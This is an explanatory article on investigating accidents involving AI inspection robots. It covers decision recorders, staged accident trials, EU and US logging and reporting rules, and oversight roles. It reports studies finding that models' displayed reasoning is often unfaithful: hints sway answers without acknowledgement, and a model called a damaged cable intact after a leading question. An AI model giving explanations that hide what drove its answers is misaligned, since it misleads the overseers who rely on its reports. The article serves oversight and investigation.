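| 1 | A recording of the surroundings that investigators can play back | Video of the robot passing the pump |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor data, user commands and movements | The gas reading and camera angle |
| 3 | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions | "Urgent work order" |
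| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | "Liquid under a hydrocarbon pump" |
| 5 | Tools for viewing the log | A timeline of the visit |

Recording the reasons for a decision matters in practice. Simple event recorders could show investigators of driverless-car accidents what went wrong but not why, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

A supplier's claim to comply with the draft standard may mean very little. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, and a user manual is enough to reach level 1 for users. A buyer should ask which level the system reaches for accident investigators.

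Winfield, Booth and colleagues consider level 3 sufficient for a hospital vacuum cleaner, for example, because the cleaner has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that chooses among many responses to a leak would need at least level 4.

### Mock accidents

The RoboTIPS project tested the black box by staging accidents and asking investigators to explain them. In 2022, two investigators correctly worked out the part a care robot had played in an accident. In 2023, other investigators found out why a toy robot dog had misbehaved in a scenario that included a software virus.

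Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of a trial in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. A volunteer playing a warehouse worker wore a powered suit that helped him lift boxes. He got into a scuffle with a colleague, carried on working alone, and later dropped a box on his face. The suit's recorder stored 12 values every second.

At the time of the second accident, all the recorded values fell to zero, and the investigators correctly concluded that the suit had lost power. But a broken recorder could also have produced zeros, so they recommended a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working. They were much less certain whether the worker had pushed his colleague, because a fault had left the recorder without data from the suit's muscle sensors.

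The investigators found the data hard to interpret and asked for a viewing tool. They also wished they had examined the log before interviewing witnesses. But they warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it covers only part of what happened.

These trials show that investigators can use such records. No second team investigated the same accident without them, so the trials don't show how much the records improve investigators' conclusions. The lead investigator of the exoskeleton accident had co-written earlier work with the project's researchers. None of the trials involved an industrial inspection robot or software that issued work orders.

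A plant could run a similar exercise cheaply by introducing a known leak, letting the software and staff respond, and asking an engineer who wasn't involved to reconstruct the decision from the records. Any question she couldn't answer would point to a field missing from them.

### Does the displayed reasoning explain the finding?

Boston Dynamics now displays "transparent reasoning" with its AI inspections, which it says shows customers "exactly how the model interprets your prompt" and the logical steps that led to the answer. For the pump, the text might be "There is a dark, reflective patch beside the base, so liquid is present." The company's announcement gives no evidence that such text matches what determined the answer. Researchers call this match "faithfulness" and often find it poor in tests.

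#### Tests with pictures

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* reports the most relevant experiment, which covered eight vision-language models. The researchers removed one object from a photograph, measured how far the model's answer probabilities shifted, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the object. Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it has a large effect.

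The relationship was weak. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), the average correlations on two sets of pictures were 0.200 and 0.129 when the model reasoned before answering. They were somewhat higher, at 0.303 and 0.264, when it answered first and then explained. This is surprising because reasoning written before an answer seems more likely to have caused it.

Another score from the same experiment was much higher, at about 90% to 95%. By this measure, an explanation fails only if removing the object changes the model's top answer and the explanation doesn't mention the object. Since the top answer rarely changed, most explanations passed automatically. A supplier that quoted only this score could make unreliable explanations look highly reliable.

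The experiment used over 5,000 pairs of everyday pictures, not photographs of pumps, and didn't include the Gemini model behind AIVI-Learning. Software did the editing and checking. In a sample of 141 cases, people found errors in about 12% of the edits and 8% of the checks. These errors may have lowered the correlations somewhat.

Two earlier papers found related problems. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025), changing the visual parts of a model's reasoning barely affected its answers, while changing the text affected them a lot. In *Journey Before Destination* (2025), Uppaal, Htut and colleagues point out that a model can reach the right answer after misdescribing an image. They used a second model to check each description against the image and had the first model rewrite the wrong ones, which reduced these errors without lowering accuracy.

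#### Tests with hints

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, adding hints such as a user's suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A 2025 experiment that Young cites found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

The wording of an inspection question can act as a hint. The model that described a damaged cable as intact had been asked to confirm that there were no major defects. Its explanation might describe smooth insulation without mentioning that the question had influenced its answer.

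Which text the customer sees also matters. In a keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their working notes but in only 28.6% of their final answers. These rates depend on the grading method. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Boston Dynamics doesn't specify whether Orbit shows the full notes or a shorter version.

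Even a detailed explanation may contain steps that didn't affect the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models on text and maths tasks by deleting one sentence of their reasoning at a time. In general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. Some of the unnecessary steps may be harmless repetition, since deleting one of two sentences that make the same point changes nothing. Models trained to reason relied more on their steps.

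#### What an investigator can use it for

The displayed text is good evidence of what a reviewer could read when she approved a finding. It can also expose a mistake, such as a description of a puddle beside the wrong pump or a misreading of the question, because anyone can check the text against the picture and the instructions.

A model's written explanation can't prove that the dark patch caused its answer. Glare may have affected the answer even if the explanation doesn't mention it. The explanation may also make a wrong finding more convincing. Winfield, Booth and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people over-confident in a model.

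Investigators can test this more directly by covering the patch in a copy of the photograph and running the copy through the same version of the model several times. If the answer usually changes to "no liquid", but stays the same when they cover an unrelated area, the patch probably affected the answer. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to ask for explanations, but consider it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial systems.

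### How long to keep the record, and whom to tell

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, so they usually wouldn't cover the refinery pump. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically, including events that help identify risks. It specifies detailed minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so a high-risk industrial system could plausibly comply without storing every photograph.

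Under Articles 19 and 26(6), the provider and the operating company must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Six months may be too short for a fault that develops slowly. If a bearing takes a year to fail, the plant could lawfully have deleted the first images that showed it looking warm.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider mustn't investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later analysis of the causes. A supplier that updates its cloud model to investigate a missed leak could easily break this rule, so its staff need a way to preserve the old version immediately.

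In the US, OSHA's process safety standard requires companies to investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release of a hazardous chemical. A large leak that did not ignite can therefore qualify. The company must start the investigation within 48 hours and identify the contributing factors. If a contractor's work was involved, the team must include one of the contractor's employees, who could be someone from the integrator.

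OSHA requires companies to keep incident investigation reports for five years, but that requirement doesn't specifically cover the robot's pictures. A plant should suspend automatic deletion as soon as an incident occurs, and keep the records of the robot's earlier visits to the same equipment as well as its last one.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, sets a much shorter deadline. A company must report an accidental release into the air within eight hours if it causes a death, an injury requiring hospital admission, or at least $1 million in property damage. The report covers basic facts such as the location, the chemical and the injuries, so the company doesn't have to explain the robot's decision in that time.

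### Assigning responsibility beforehand

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend defining the roles of everyone who develops, runs and maintains an AI system, partly to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident. They also advise giving the AI its own identity in the logs. If an agent creates work orders under the planner's account, an investigator can't tell the agent's decisions from the planner's.

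The agencies don't assign particular actions to particular jobs. A plant could use a table like this one and replace the job titles with names.

| Action | Who authorises it | Who monitors it | Who may suspend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store a finding | Inspection manager | Inspection engineer, who looks for missing visits | Inspection manager |
| Alert the control room | Operations manager | Shift supervisor | Control-room operator |
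| Create a work order | Maintenance manager | Maintenance planner | Planner or shift supervisor |
| Dispatch a crew | Maintenance and operations managers | Dispatcher | Shift supervisor or anyone in the crew |
| Lower a priority or close a hazard finding | Planner, case by case | Inspection engineer, who audits a sample | Shift supervisor |
| Change a process setting within fixed limits | Site manager, after a safety review | Control-room operator | Control-room operator |
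| Shut down equipment | Site manager, for the safety instrumented system only | Control-room operator | Site manager, through the formal bypass procedure |
| Update the AI model or its limits | Site manager, through management of change | Inspection engineer, who reruns the test pictures | Inspection manager |

Each monitoring or suspension role needs someone available whenever the software can act. If work orders go out at three in the morning, the shift supervisor must have permission to stop them and a working control to do so. The plant also needs enough trained people to resume manual rounds. Otherwise, the supervisor may hesitate to suspend a faulty system because nobody would be checking for leaks.
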